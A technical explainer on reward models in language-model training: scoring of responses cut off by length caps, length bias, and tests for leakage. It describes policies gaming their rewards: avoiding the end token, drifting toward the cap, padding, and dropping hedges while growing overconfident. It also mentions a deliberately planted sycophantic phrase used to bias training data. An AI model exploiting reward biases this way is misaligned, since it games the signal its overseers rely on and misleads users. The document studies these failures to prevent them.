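A score of −1 is a penalty only if finished responses generally score higher. Ziegler and colleagues rescaled their reward model so that the original language model's responses had an average score of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, which put −1 one standard deviation below the average. If the scores followed a bell curve, about 16% of the original model's responses would have scored lower. In some experiments they retrained the reward model 19 times while the policy was learning, and the rescaling kept −1 one standard deviation below the original model's average.

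Huang and colleagues fixed the average score but not the spread. Their reward models had standard deviations of 1.4 to 1.9, so if the scores of finished summaries were normally distributed around zero, 23% to 30% would be below −1.

In the example of the man's Reddit post, giving unfinished responses a fixed score of −1 would rank them above two finished summaries, one from the model trained only by imitation (−3.42) and one written by a human (−1.66). It would also raise the score of the worst response, the base model's broken-off text, by 5.7 points, from −6.72 to −1.

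These numbers illustrate a risk, not an observed failure. They come from one post and one reward model, and Huang and colleagues report that their trained model always learns to end its summaries with an EOS token. A policy that already writes well earns more reward by finishing. The summary from their RLHF-trained model scored 2.87, and leaving it unfinished would have lowered its score by 3.87 points, to −1. The danger is greater early in training, or on prompts where even a good response scores badly. If the expected reward for finishing is −3, a policy can gain 2 points by never emitting an EOS token.

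The summary from their DPO-trained model is harder to classify. The paper prints it without an EOS token, but it ends with a question mark and reads as complete. The token may be missing only from the printed table. If it was also missing from the response, the trick would have replaced the score of 1.35 with −1, even though a human reader would have seen nothing wrong.

The penalty can be defined relative to the other scores, which avoids having to choose a constant score. *Nemotron-Cascade* does this for responses that mix languages. Because the reward model's scores are unbounded, such a response gets the lowest score in the batch minus 10. The same rule would always rank responses cut off by the length cap last.

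However, such a large penalty distorts the comparison between the finished responses. If the four responses in the recipe example were the whole batch, the capped one's −12 would lower the average to −3. Even the recipe that scored −2 would then have a positive advantage, so training would make it more likely. GRPO would also divide by a much larger standard deviation, which would shrink the difference in advantage between the best and worst finished recipes to about a quarter of its size without the capped response.

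The penalty's strength can also change during training. Yang and colleagues describe a method, LEASH, that strengthens the penalty when responses exceed a target length and weakens it when they are shorter.

### Leaving capped responses out of the update

Reaching a length cap that exists to save time and memory is weak evidence of how good a response would have been. Some engineers therefore exclude capped responses from the update, so that the policy becomes neither more nor less likely to write them. This is called masking, or overlong filtering in DAPO, a training recipe for reasoning models.

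The result depends on when the program removes the capped response. If it masks that response only after computing the group's average, the unreliable score affects the other responses' advantages. The table shows this for the four recipes, assuming a raw score of −4 for the capped one and omitting GRPO's division by the standard deviation.

| Treatment of the capped recipe | Recipe scoring 1.5 | Recipe scoring 0.5 | Recipe scoring −2 | Capped recipe |
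|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use the raw score | 2.5 | 1.5 | −1 | −3 |
| Replace it with −1 | 1.75 | 0.75 | −1.75 | −0.75 |
| Mask after averaging | 2.5 | 1.5 | −1 | 0 |
| Mask before averaging | 1.5 | 0.5 | −2 | 0 |

Only the last method keeps the capped recipe from affecting the other recipes. Replacing the capped recipe's score with −1 means that training discourages it less than the finished recipe that scored −2.

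Masking also removes the policy's incentive to finish. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) examines this with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. A truncated response typically gets 0 because its final answer is missing, even if that answer would have been correct. A policy can therefore improve its average reward by reasoning better or by finishing more often. For example, if 70% of responses finish and 60% of those are correct, overall accuracy is 42%. If 85% finish and 60% of those are still correct, accuracy rises to 51% without any improvement in reasoning.

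The report tested masking as a way to reduce the noise that truncated responses add to the training signal. With masking, accuracy among the finished responses continued to rise. But the report found that giving truncated responses negative advantages made the policy use fewer tokens and preserved its ability to improve in later stages of training. *Nemotron-Cascade* also leaves masking off to encourage shorter responses.

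The Skywork experiments used a rule that checks answers, so they don't show how masking works with a reward model fitted to human comparisons. Masking could be riskier with such a model. If the model tends to score longer responses higher, masking would let the policy write up to and beyond the cap with no penalty for responses that fail to finish.

A fixed reward for every capped response has a different weakness. If all the responses in a group hit the cap, they get the same reward, so every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. *DLER* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) gave truncated responses a reward of zero and sampled 16 responses per prompt. At the start of training, all 16 received zero for nearly half the prompts, mainly because they exceeded the cap. The policy therefore learned mostly from easy prompts with short answers. Without further measures, its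 responses settled at around 2,000 tokens, half the cap.

Tighter caps also made the training signal noisier. The average variance of the advantages within a group rose from 0.29 with a cap of 16,000 tokens to 0.40 with a cap of 4,000. Liu and colleagues kept the zero reward but changed the training algorithm. They normalized rewards over the whole batch instead of each group, relaxed a limit on how far an update can raise a token's probability, and replaced prompts on which every response received the same reward. Responses became more than 70% shorter with no loss of accuracy. With these changes in place, more elaborate length penalties gave finer control over the balance between length and accuracy but no better overall results. As in the Skywork experiments, a rule checked the answers.

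### Penalizing length before the cap

DAPO also includes a soft penalty that begins before the cap and grows with length. *ReToolSQL* (2026), which trains a model to turn questions into database queries, starts the penalty at 6,000 tokens and has a cap of 8,000. Between those limits, a response of L tokens receives

penalty = −0.5 × (L − 6,000) / 2,000.

A response of 7,000 tokens loses 0.25, and one that reaches the cap loses 0.5. Unlike a fixed penalty, this penalty increases gradually, so if one response in a group has 7,000 tokens and another has 7,900, the shorter one loses less reward. The policy can therefore learn to shorten its responses before they hit the cap.

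The penalty also affects finished responses. A complete and correct answer of 7,500 tokens loses 0.375 only because of where an engineer set the cap. *FLOORA* (2026), on a language model that designs floor plans, uses a similar penalty with a maximum of 1, implemented in the open-source library TRL. The paper states that the penalty does not encourage shorter responses, which is true only below the length where the penalty starts. Above that length, every token saved increases the reward.

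In *ReToolSQL*, the penalty is one part of a weighted sum, and the largest part is whether the query returns the right result. That works because a program can check the query whatever the response's length. With a learned reward model, a capped response would still need a score from the last token of its text. Subtracting 0.5 doesn't fix a score that could be −4 or +4, so a soft penalty has to be combined with masking or a missing-EOS penalty. It also has to match the scale of the scores, because a maximum of 0.5 would hardly matter if finished responses differed by several points.

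### Checking completeness before scoring

In *RUBAS*, Loye, Su and colleagues (2026) train agents, language models that use tools such as web search over several turns, to act safely. They apply a rubric, a checklist written for the particular task, only to complete runs. A run that doesn't reach its stopping condition, typically because it hit the token limit, automatically gets −0.5. They reason that the rubric can't reliably judge an incomplete run.

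The rubric's score runs from −1 to 1. With equal weights, a run that meets a share p of the criteria scores

2p − 1.

A finished run that meets fewer than a quarter of the criteria scores less than an unfinished one. The agent also loses 0.6 if it omits its reasoning from the final response, so a finished run without reasoning needs to meet 55% of the criteria to equal an unfinished one.

In one of Loye and colleagues' baselines, a second model judges whether the run was safe. A safe run earns 1, an unsafe one −1 and an unfinished one −0.5. An agent that can't find a safe way to finish would therefore score higher by using up its tokens than by finishing unsafely. Loye and colleagues don't report that their agents did this, and with their full method the average risk score of one model fell from 52.7% to 15.9%. But this baseline and one other also include the completeness condition, so comparing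 the full method with them doesn't test that condition.

Like the missing-EOS penalty, the −0.5 does not depend on what the agent did before the cut. In *FrogNano* (2026), which trains a coding agent, the reward for a truncated run depends on whether it solved the task. A run that solves the task and finishes gets 1, minus a small deduction if it used many tokens. A run that solves the task but hits a limit gets 0.5, and a run that fails gets 0. As long as the deduction stays below 0.5, a correct run earns more by finishing than by hitting a limit.

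One can check whether an agent's code solves the task even if the agent never declared itself done. An ordinary reward model can't judge an unfinished response in the same way. An engineer could add an EOS token to the truncated text, score it as a finished answer, and then subtract a penalty for the truncation.

### When responses drift towards the cap

If the reward doesn't depend on finishing, a policy can end up hitting the cap most of the time. Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, observed this while training an 8-billion-parameter model on legal and financial questions with a cap of 5,000 tokens per response. At the start, responses averaged about 1,900 tokens on the legal questions and 2,400 on the financial ones. By the end, the average was about 4,900 tokens, and 35% to 96% of responses were truncated, depending on the run. In one run on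 financial questions, the truncated share rose from 9% to 96%.

The rewards in these experiments came from verifiers, language models that check each response against a rubric, rather than from a reward model fitted to human comparisons. The drift is therefore not evidence that a reward model had learned anything about endings. It occurred with every verifier that Plesner and colleagues tried on these questions.

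A likely reason is that the rubric gives points for each criterion a response meets, and the published formula has no term for finishing. Suppose a rubric has 12 criteria with equal positive weights. A finished response that meets six of them scores 0.5, while one that meets eight before the cap cuts it off scores 0.67. Training also used effectively no KL penalty to keep the policy close to its starting point. Plesner and colleagues say they can't tell whether the extra text was useful elaboration, padding or a way of exploiting the verifiers.

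In *PAEC* (2026), by contrast, the share of responses truncated by a 3,072-token cap started at about a tenth and fell as the policy adapted. A rule-based checker rewarded correct final answers to reasoning problems, so a response cut off before its final answer could not earn a positive reward, however good its reasoning. In the legal and financial tasks, a truncated response kept the points it had already earned.

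With a learned reward model, either outcome is possible. If the value at the last token mostly reflects how much useful content the response contains, the policy may drift towards the cap. A missing-EOS penalty would counteract this if finished responses score well above the penalty.

The penalty would not prevent every problem with length, because responses can also become too short to reach the cap. When Plesner and colleagues trained a smaller model on medical questions with one of the weakest verifiers, the average response shrank from 808 tokens to about one.

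## Response length as the main route for leakage

If two responses both end in an EOS token, the token's presence can't help a reward model predict which one the rater preferred. The model can still use their lengths, which it can infer from the token's position. If the score includes an amount a for each token, these amounts cancel in the comparison only when the two responses are equally long, which is rare. As with summed token rewards, training tends to raise a if the longer response wins more often than not.

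Length can also help a reward model predict the preferred response in far more comparisons than a missing EOS token can. In the earlier example, where only 10% of pairs were mixed, the missing token raised accuracy from 50% to 53%. If almost every pair differs in length and the longer response wins 60% of the time, always picking the longer one gives about 60% accuracy.

### How much of the reward depends on length

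*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) measured this dependence with 7-billion-parameter LLaMA models and three public datasets. In WebGPT, people chose between answers to open-ended questions. Stack pairs answers from the StackExchange forums and labels them by users' upvotes. In RLCD, a language model wrote both responses, one after an instruction such as "generate unhelpful outputs", and the instruction determined the label.

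| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer response preferred | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Reward model's accuracy | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Correlation between score and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average tokens before PPO | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens after PPO | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |

The correlations are calculated across eight responses to the same prompt, so they don't arise merely because some questions need longer answers. They are surprisingly high given how weakly length predicts the labels. In WebGPT, the longer answer wins only 55.7% of the time, yet the correlation is 0.72.

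To find out why, Singhal and colleagues tracked the reward model's score difference for each training pair over several passes through the data. For most pairs the difference stayed near zero, so the model had learned little about them. Where the difference was large, the model usually favoured the longer response, and most of its confident mistakes were on pairs where the shorter response was labelled as better. A small set of easy pairs may have taught the model to rely on length much more than the labels as a whole justify.

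To compute the last row of the table, Singhal and colleagues sorted responses by length into bins 20 tokens wide. They compared the average reward in each bin before and after PPO, then averaged these gains across the bins, weighted by the number of responses. If PPO had improved answers without changing their length, this average would equal the total gain in reward. For WebGPT, it was 2% of the total gain.

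That 2% is less certain than it looks, because WebGPT answers before and after PPO hardly overlap in length, so few can be compared at similar lengths. In a run with a stronger KL penalty, which kept the policy closer to its starting point, the share of the gain not explained by length was 15.1% for WebGPT, 56.5% for Stack and 19.1% for RLCD. Length still accounts for most of the gain in WebGPT and RLCD, and for a little under half in Stack.

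### Rewarding nothing but length

Singhal and colleagues then removed the reward model and trained policies with a reward that ignores content:

R(y) = 1 − |len(y)/L − 1|.

The target length L was 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. For WebGPT, a 78-token answer gets a reward of 0.5 and a 156-token answer gets 1, regardless of content. The usual KL penalty still applied.

Language models acting as raters then compared each policy with the model it started from. The policies trained only for length won 56% of comparisons on WebGPT, 59% on Stack and 64% on RLCD. Those trained with the learned reward models won 58%, 58% and 63%.

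The simulated raters may prefer long answers, so Singhal and colleagues added a control: they sampled eight answers from the starting model and kept the longest. On WebGPT, these answers averaged 141 tokens and won 48% of the time, while the length-trained policy's answers averaged 118 tokens and won 56%. On RLCD, the control answers were also longer and won less often. Training for length therefore changed something besides length. Without the KL penalty, the length-trained policies won only 53% of the time on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty prevents repetition, which leads the policy to add descriptive text instead.

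### Attempts to break the link

Some of their remedies changed the PPO stage. They tripled the KL penalty, rescaled the rewards, subtracted a length penalty, or replaced long outputs with other responses in the batch. Replacing long outputs resembles masking with a threshold set well below the cap. Wherever training worked, the policy still wrote more than the starting model and earned less reward than with ordinary PPO. The length penalty stopped the reward from rising on WebGPT and Stack, and replacing long outputs did the same on Stack and RLCD.

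Changing the comparison data had a larger effect. One method discards pairs until the longer response wins as often as the shorter one at every difference in length. On Stack, this reduced the correlation with length from 0.55 to −0.09. The resulting policy averaged 148 tokens, shorter than the starting model's 203, and beat the ordinary PPO policy in 57% of comparisons. But on WebGPT, balancing cut the reward model's accuracy to 52.6%, barely better than guessing, and on RLCD the correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.62.

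Another method adds pairs in which a response to the right prompt is preferred to a response to an unrelated one. These pairs don't target length, but the correlations with length still fell to between 0.35 and 0.43, with no loss of accuracy. Outputs didn't reliably get shorter, however. On RLCD the policy averaged 112 tokens, more than with ordinary PPO.

Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, found the same tendency in a reward model trained on comparisons of helpful and harmless responses. When they scored 4,000 outputs from a model trained by imitation, longer outputs clearly tended to score higher, though they plot this result without giving a coefficient. On the dataset's own evaluation responses, the correlations between length and score for three reward models were 0.18, 0.28 and 0.39.

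Their remedy trains two reward models together and combines their outputs to predict the raters' choices. The main model has 7 billion parameters. The other has 560 million, a higher learning rate and random noise added to its input, so it can learn little beyond coarse features such as length. Training then puts less pressure on the main model to learn those features, and PPO uses only the main model's score. The three correlations fell to 0.15, 0.22 and 0.30. In one experiment, responses were 15% shorter than with an ordinary reward model, and human raters gave the new policy a win rate of 57%, counting ties as half. But the training does not force the small model to learn length specifically, so it may also learn simple features that raters had good reason to like.

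### Length in DPO

DPO has no separate reward model, but it also lengthens responses. Singhal and colleagues saw the average length rise from 100 to 164 tokens on WebGPT. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) studied two datasets in which preferred responses are only slightly longer than rejected ones, at 79.6 tokens against 75.7 in dialogue and 37.9 against 35.2 in the summaries from Stiennon and colleagues. DPO policies trained on these datasets wrote responses that were on average about twice as long as those in the data.

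Park and colleagues also found that DPO's implicit reward was almost unrelated to length on the responses in the dataset, but that length explained 30% to 46% of its variance on the policy's own responses (a correlation of 0.55 to 0.68). They conclude that the bias appears when the policy moves beyond its training data. If so, an engineer who checks only the original comparisons could miss it.

But some of that correlation follows from the formula for DPO's reward, which sums the same log-ratios as the KL penalty. On the policy's own responses, this sum tends to grow with length even if DPO has learned nothing about length. That makes the 30% to 46% weaker evidence of a learned bias, though it doesn't explain why the responses doubled in length.

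To counter the bias, Park and colleagues add a term to the loss:

L = −log sigmoid(r_chosen − r_rejected + α(N_chosen − N_rejected)).

The term attributes part of the rater's choice to length, so the policy learns less when the rater picks the longer response and more when the rater picks the shorter one. Suppose α is 0.01, the two rewards are equal and the chosen response is 50 tokens longer. The loss then assigns that choice a probability of sigmoid(0.5), or 62%, so training pushes the rewards apart with a strength of 0.38 instead of 0.5. If the chosen response is 50 tokens shorter, the strength is 0.62.

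With this loss, Park and colleagues raised win rates by close to 20% in dialogue and 15% in summarisation, compared with ordinary DPO runs that produced equally short answers by staying closer to the reference model. The judge was GPT-4, which tends to favour long answers.

### Newer ways of removing the bias

A fixed penalty per token assumes that each extra token raises the score by the same amount. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, instead train a small network f to predict the reward model's score from the number of tokens N alone. They then train the reward model with

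L = L_BT + |ρ(r, f(N))|,

where L_BT is the Bradley-Terry loss and ρ is the correlation, computed over a batch. The second term penalises scores that length can predict. Training switches between the two networks every eight steps, so f keeps up with whatever dependence on length remains.

The fitted curve rises almost linearly up to about 100 tokens, then flattens and in some cases dips slightly. The dip could come from a length cap in the comparison data, because the longest responses would include unfinished ones that raters disliked, or from raters disliking rambling. These explanations can't be distinguished from the curve alone.

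Zhao and colleagues tested each reward model separately on pairs where the longer response had won and pairs where it had lost.

| Reward model | All pairs | Longer response won | Longer response lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary | 70.1% | 80.7% | 56.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fixed length penalty | 70.5% | 79.8% | 59.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, bias fitting | 69.8% | 73.6% | 65.7% |
| Gemma2-9B, ordinary | 66.4% | 80.9% | 47.6% |
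| Gemma2-9B, fixed length penalty | 67.3% | 79.4% | 51.8% |
| Gemma2-9B, bias fitting | 67.3% | 69.1% | 66.4% |

The ordinary Gemma reward model is less accurate than chance on pairs where the shorter response was preferred. Bias fitting removes most of this gap but changes overall accuracy by less than a percentage point, so overall accuracy is a poor measure of how much a reward model relies on length. When Zhao and colleagues used the Gemma models to pick the best of eight responses, bias fitting reduced the average length of the chosen response from 179 tokens to 123 and raised the length-adjusted win rate from 62.9% to 66.7%.

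*Beyond Reward Hacking* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter criterion. It sorts responses into bins by length and requires the whole distribution of scores, not just the average, to be similar in every bin:

L = L_BT + λ × sum over pairs of bins of MMD(P_m, P_m′).

P_m is the distribution of scores in bin m, and MMD (maximum mean discrepancy) measures how far apart two distributions are. If longer responses are better on average, this penalty also removes some of the reward that reflects their quality. A second version therefore compares bins only among chosen responses and, separately, only among rejected ones. Chosen responses can then be both longer and higher-scoring than rejected ones without a penalty.

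In plots from Wang and colleagues, larger values of λ led the reward model to rank shorter responses higher, and the policies balanced length and win rate better than those trained with an ordinary length penalty. The paper gives exact numbers for a different bias, which the researchers planted in the data by starting the chosen response with "Yes, you are right." in 80% of pairs and the rejected response with it in the other 20%. With an ordinary reward model, the phrase appeared in all 50 sampled responses for 93% of test prompts. The penalty reduced this to 63%, and the version that treats chosen and rejected responses separately reduced it to 20%.

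Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, shortened responses without mentioning length in the loss. Their batch-wise regularisation adds the square of the batch's average score:

L = L_BT + λ × (average of all scores in the batch)².

Hong and colleagues argue that ordinary training produces extreme scores, especially on unfamiliar text, and that this loss term restrains them. The formula as printed penalises the average score, so it pushes every score in a batch equally. The gradient they print is instead proportional to each response's own score, as if the loss penalised each squared score separately, which fits their explanation better. With 8-billion-parameter reward models, they report responses 40% shorter and a 7% higher win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test that compares answers to a fixed set of instructions. Some of the excess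 length in RLHF may therefore come from reward models' general unreliability on new text rather than a specific bias toward length.

### When the bias moves elsewhere

Shorter responses don't show that a reward model has become better. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a 3-billion-parameter policy with GRPO and the reward

r(x, y) − λN/100,

where N is the number of tokens and λ was 0, 4 or 8. They ran each setting with four random seeds. As λ rose, the average response shrank from 204 tokens to 170, as intended. But accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%, while the policy's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Its confidence also became a poorer guide to whether it was right. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, so a multiple-choice test alone would have missed the damage.

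With λ = 0, accuracy and confidence stayed where they had been before training, so the penalty caused the change. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. They argue that many features that raise the score are related, and a policy that can no longer gain from one will exploit another. Hedges such as "I may be wrong, but" take up tokens, and reward models tend to give confident answers higher scores, so under a length penalty, dropping hedges can raise the reward in two ways. The experiment can't easily separate these effects, because a policy under pressure to be brief might drop its hedges even if confidence didn't affect the reward model's score.

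A correction for length can also go too far. Lamparth and colleagues retested a published method that estimates the effect of length from responses of similar length and subtracts it. Across five reward models, the average size of the correlation between score and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037 when answers to different prompts were pooled. This pooled figure is the wrong measure, because the policy only chooses among answers to the same prompt. Among answers to the same prompt, four of the models now favoured shorter responses, and for three of them this new bias was larger than the original one. On a set of mathematics problems, all five models favoured longer answers after the correction.

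They also prove that no score computed on a fixed set of test responses can distinguish a successful correction from a substitution or an overcorrection, even if the tester knows every response's true quality. Their proof constructs four starting policies with the same reward model, correction and test results. The correction works for one policy and fails in a different way for each of the other three. They also reviewed 30 published works on correcting reward biases, including those by Singhal et al. and Park et al., and found none that reports enough to establish that it removed a bias cleanly.

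### Fuller answers or an artefact

All these methods try to remove the effect of length, but an answer can be longer because it contains more. Singhal and colleagues give the example of a multiple-choice question about which mixture a magnet will separate. Before PPO, the policy answers paper cups and plastic cups. After PPO, it correctly chooses iron nails and aluminium nails, then adds a long, partly wrong explanation. A rater would be right to prefer the second answer, but sorting by length would put the two answers in different bins, and much of the improvement would count as an effect of length.

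The binned figures therefore show how closely reward and length rise together, but they don't measure how much of the reward is undeserved. The control in the length-only experiment also suggests that some of it is deserved, since simulated raters preferred the answers of a policy pushed to write more over longer answers from the starting model. Zhao and colleagues concede that people often favour detailed answers and sometimes ask for them, so the right correlation between length and preference may not be zero.

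The direction of the length bias also depends on what raters judge. When Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model on comparisons of harmlessness, its scores correlated with length at about −0.3, and PPO did not lengthen the responses. A short refusal is often the most harmless answer. The sign of the bias thus reflects the labels rather than a built-in preference for long text in reward models.

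The main reason to think the link between length and reward is an artefact is that it is much stronger than the raters' preference for longer answers. Raters choose the longer answer only 55.7% of the time, yet length and reward have a correlation of 0.72. The policy also doubles its response length, although preferred and rejected responses differ by only three or four tokens. Part of the link is probably a fair preference for fuller answers, which the reward model exaggerates because length is easier to learn than quality.

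### What length has to do with stopping

Length bias is not a form of leakage just because where a response stops determines its length. Suppose a rater compares two complete bread recipes and prefers the longer one. If she prefers it because it includes the oven temperature, she has a good reason. If she prefers it because it looks thorough, although the extra paragraph only repeats the ingredients, she has made a mistake. But she read and judged that paragraph, and the label correctly records her choice, so the reward model's error comes from her judgment and not from how the response was stopped.

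A reward model that turns raters' slight preference for length into a strong one has generalised badly from their judgements. This exaggeration isn't leakage either, because the model received only information that the raters gave.

Leakage in the strict sense requires length to correlate with the label through something that nobody judged. RLCD comes closest to this, because no rater compared its responses and the label depends only on which instruction the language model received. The helpful instruction tended to produce longer text, so length helps predict the instruction and therefore the label. Human comparisons can have the same problem, as in the earlier example of a wordy model and a brief one, and a length cap can add to it.

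The correlations that Singhal, Shen and Park and their colleagues report combine all these effects. Most of what they measured on human comparisons could be a real or mistaken preference, and their figures don't show how large the rest is.

### Length bias and the cap

Length bias becomes a truncation problem once the policy writes longer responses to raise its reward. On WebGPT, the average reward rose from −0.45 to 0.25 while the average length rose from 100 to 230 tokens, or about 0.005 per extra token. At that rate, a policy that writes 256 tokens instead of 200 gains about 0.3. If 256 is the cap and truncation is not penalized, the policy gets a higher reward by running into the cap than by finishing at 200. Responses in the verifier study by Plesner and colleagues similarly drifted to their cap.

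This seems to have happened on Stack. After PPO, the answers averaged 257 tokens with the generation limit set at 256, so nearly all of them must have reached it. One printed answer, about loops in C, breaks off after "The user defines", and another, about how men and women speak Korean, breaks off after "differentiate between dialect". Singhal and colleagues note that this policy tended to write without limit. They also suggest that length accounts for less of the reward gain on Stack because the cap left responses little room to grow. A cap can therefore make a reward model look less dependent on length than it is.

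A policy that always reaches the cap also stops receiving any signal about where to end. For WebGPT, Singhal and colleagues set a maximum length of 156 tokens during PPO, but the trained policy averaged 230 tokens when they later allowed 256. If the 156 tokens applied to the response alone, the cap must have cut off a large share of the later training responses. In that case, nothing after token 156 could affect the reward, so training did not favor stopping at 160 tokens over stopping at 250.

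A missing-EOS penalty restores the policy's reason to end its response, but it does not remove the length bias. If a truncated response gets −1 and each extra token still adds 0.005, the best strategy is to write almost to the cap and then finish. The truncation rate will then be low, even though the policy is still padding its answers.

Length bias can also hide a learned penalty for truncation. Suppose a reward model adds 0.005 per token but has learned from mixed pairs to subtract 0.3 when the EOS token is missing. A truncated response of 256 tokens then scores about the same as a finished response of 200 tokens and equal quality. An engineer who compares the average scores of truncated and finished responses might see no difference and conclude that the scores don't depend on how responses end.

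## How to test a reward model for leakage

Comparing average scores can miss leakage, so better tests separate the effect of the ending from the effects of whatever accompanies it. The easiest test uses only the comparison data and checks whether it contains a cue that a reward model could learn. Stronger tests examine a trained reward model's scores, and the strongest retrains the model on altered data.

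### Predicting the label from the ending

An engineer can start by checking whether endings predict the raters' choices. Let e be 1 for a response that ended with an EOS token and 0 for one that hit a length cap. A logistic regression then estimates

P(rater prefers A) = sigmoid(c(e_A − e_B)).

If both responses ended the same way, the prediction is 50% whatever c is, so only mixed pairs determine c. If the finished response wins 80% of them, as in the earlier example, c is about 1.39. Accuracy on mixed pairs needs to be reported separately, because even a cue this strong barely changes overall accuracy.

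If finished responses win 60% of mixed pairs, an engineer needs just under 200 of these pairs for an 80% chance of detecting the difference from 50% at the usual 5% significance level. If only 1% of pairs are mixed, collecting that many takes nearly 20,000 comparisons.

The same regression works with length in place of e. If stop reasons weren't recorded, length can also stand in for them. A rater can hardly tell 250 tokens from 256, so if responses of exactly 256 tokens lose much more often than slightly shorter ones, a 256-token cap is probably the reason.

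A cue in the data isn't necessarily leakage, because raters may have seen and disliked the cut-off sentences. To check this, an engineer can repeat the test on truncated responses that end at a full stop, although raters may still notice missing content, such as the last step of a recipe. The cue may also come from differences between the models that wrote the responses, which the engineer can check by using only pairs from the same model. Some datasets have many such pairs. In the data for Stiennon and colleagues' final reward models, they make up about 26,800 of some 64,700 comparisons.

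A reward model may score endings differently even if endings don't predict the labels in its training comparisons. Its value for the EOS token could be left over from its starting weights. Its scores can also depend strongly on a cue that only weakly predicts the labels, as Singhal and colleagues found with length on WebGPT.

### Controlling for length with a regression

Stiennon and colleagues wanted to know whether raters preferred their models' summaries merely because they were longer. They fitted a logistic regression to the human comparisons, using the identity of each policy and the logarithm of the ratio of the summaries' lengths. One can write such a model as

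log-odds that A wins = u_A − u_B + b log(N_A/N_B),

where u is the strength of a policy and N the length of a summary. The logarithm treats the step from 20 to 40 tokens like the step from 100 to 200. To compare two policies at equal length, they set the log ratio to zero, which leaves only u_A − u_B.

Controlling for summary length lowered raters' preference for the RLHF-trained models' summaries over human-written ones by about 5 percentage points. Raters would still have preferred the larger model's summaries about 65% of the time. Length explained about a third of that model's advantage over a model of the same size trained only by imitation.

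Suppose such a drop took the preference from 70% to 65%, which lowers the log-odds from 0.85 to 0.62. If the model's summaries were typically 20% longer (an invented figure), the log of the length ratio would be 0.18 and b would be about 1.25.

The method has to extrapolate if the policies' output lengths don't overlap. Stiennon and colleagues kept only posts with human-written summaries of 24 to 48 tokens, partly because their RLHF-trained models tended to write close to the upper limit.

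It also assumes that extra length helps every policy equally. That seems doubtful given their results on news articles, where they used a linear regression to predict ratings from 1 to 7. An extra 100 characters was associated with a rise of 0.14 points for human-written summaries and 1.28 points for summaries from the smaller RLHF-trained model.

Controlling for length can also remove a fair preference. A baseline that copied an article's first three sentences averaged 475 characters and a rating of 6.23, compared with 314 characters and 5.54 for the human-written summaries. Using a regression, Stiennon and colleagues estimated that shortening the baseline to 314 characters would lower its rating to 5.68, removing most of its advantage. But raters may have been right to value the extra information. When the researchers examined some of these judgments, they found that the human-written summaries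 often left out a key point.

Their regression describes raters, not a reward model. To test a reward model, an engineer can add the ending to the formula:

log-odds that A wins = u_A − u_B + b log(N_A/N_B) + c(e_A − e_B).

The engineer fits this formula twice on the same pairs, once to the raters' choices and once to the probabilities that the reward model assigns to those choices. If c is 0.5 for the raters and 1.4 for the reward model, the reward model responds to endings more strongly than the raters did. This doesn't prove leakage, because truncated responses may have other faults that the formula omits, and the reward model may penalize those faults more than the raters do.

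Small edits to the text allow a more direct comparison. Stiennon and colleagues asked people to improve summaries by changing as little as possible. Their larger reward model preferred the edited version 82.8% of the time, and a separate group of raters preferred it 84.1% of the time. When the edit shortened the summary, the rate fell to 62.6% for the reward model and 76.4% for the raters. The raters' rate is the right benchmark because they also preferred shortening edits less often. The reward model's rate was almost 14 points lower, which is good evidence of a bias towards length beyond the raters' own preference.

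### Four versions of one response

An engineer can change how a response ends, without changing its text, by adding or removing the EOS token. To test for leakage, the engineer scores a finished response and a copy cut off partway through, each with and without the token. The scores in this example are invented.

| | With EOS | Without EOS | EOS effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete text | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
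| Cut text | 1.2 | −0.6 | 1.8 |
| Text effect | 0.8 | 1.1 | |

The EOS token adds 1.5 points to the complete text and 1.8 to the cut text, or 1.65 on average. Completing the text adds 0.8 points with an EOS token and 1.1 without one, or 0.95 on average. The interaction is 1.5 − 1.8 = −0.3, so the token adds slightly less to the complete text. If the reward model treated the token as a sign that the writer meant to stop, we would expect it to add more to the complete text, because stopping mid-sentence is a fault.

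In ordinary use, a complete response usually has an EOS token and a truncated one doesn't. Comparing only those two versions gives a gap of 2.6 points, the sum of the average effects of the token and of truncation. The token accounts for 1.65 points of that gap, but an engineer who made only this comparison might attribute all of it to unfinished text.

The text effect may be a fair preference, because a rater can see that the text is incomplete. It also includes the effect of length, because the cut version is shorter. To separate incompleteness from length, an engineer can compare the reward for a response cut right after a full stop with the reward for the same response cut a few tokens later, mid-sentence. The two versions have almost the same length and content, so most of the difference in reward comes from the broken sentence.

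The EOS effect can't reflect a judgment of the text, since a rater would read the same words with or without the token. But it may not be leakage either. If every response in the comparisons had an EOS token, removing it takes the reward model off its training distribution, where Huang and colleagues call the score undefined. Removing the token also moves the read-out position to the last word.

Nikulkov's results give an idea of how large the resulting error might be. In his seven ordinary reward models, the mean squared difference between earlier values and the final score ranged from 2.1 to 20.6, or typical gaps of about 1.4 to 4.5 points. These averages cover every position in the response, and the gap at the last word may be smaller. Still, an EOS effect of 1.5 could easily arise without leakage.

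If the training data rarely had an EOS token in mid-sentence, the cut text with an EOS token is also an unusual input, and only the complete text with its token is typical.

If the reward model computes its score at a reserved token, the engineer can keep that token in all four versions and vary only the policy's EOS token, so the read-out position doesn't change. The engineer can also replace the EOS token with something else that means little to a reader, such as a line break. If the score falls as much as it did when the EOS token was missing, the reward model may be reacting to an unusual input.

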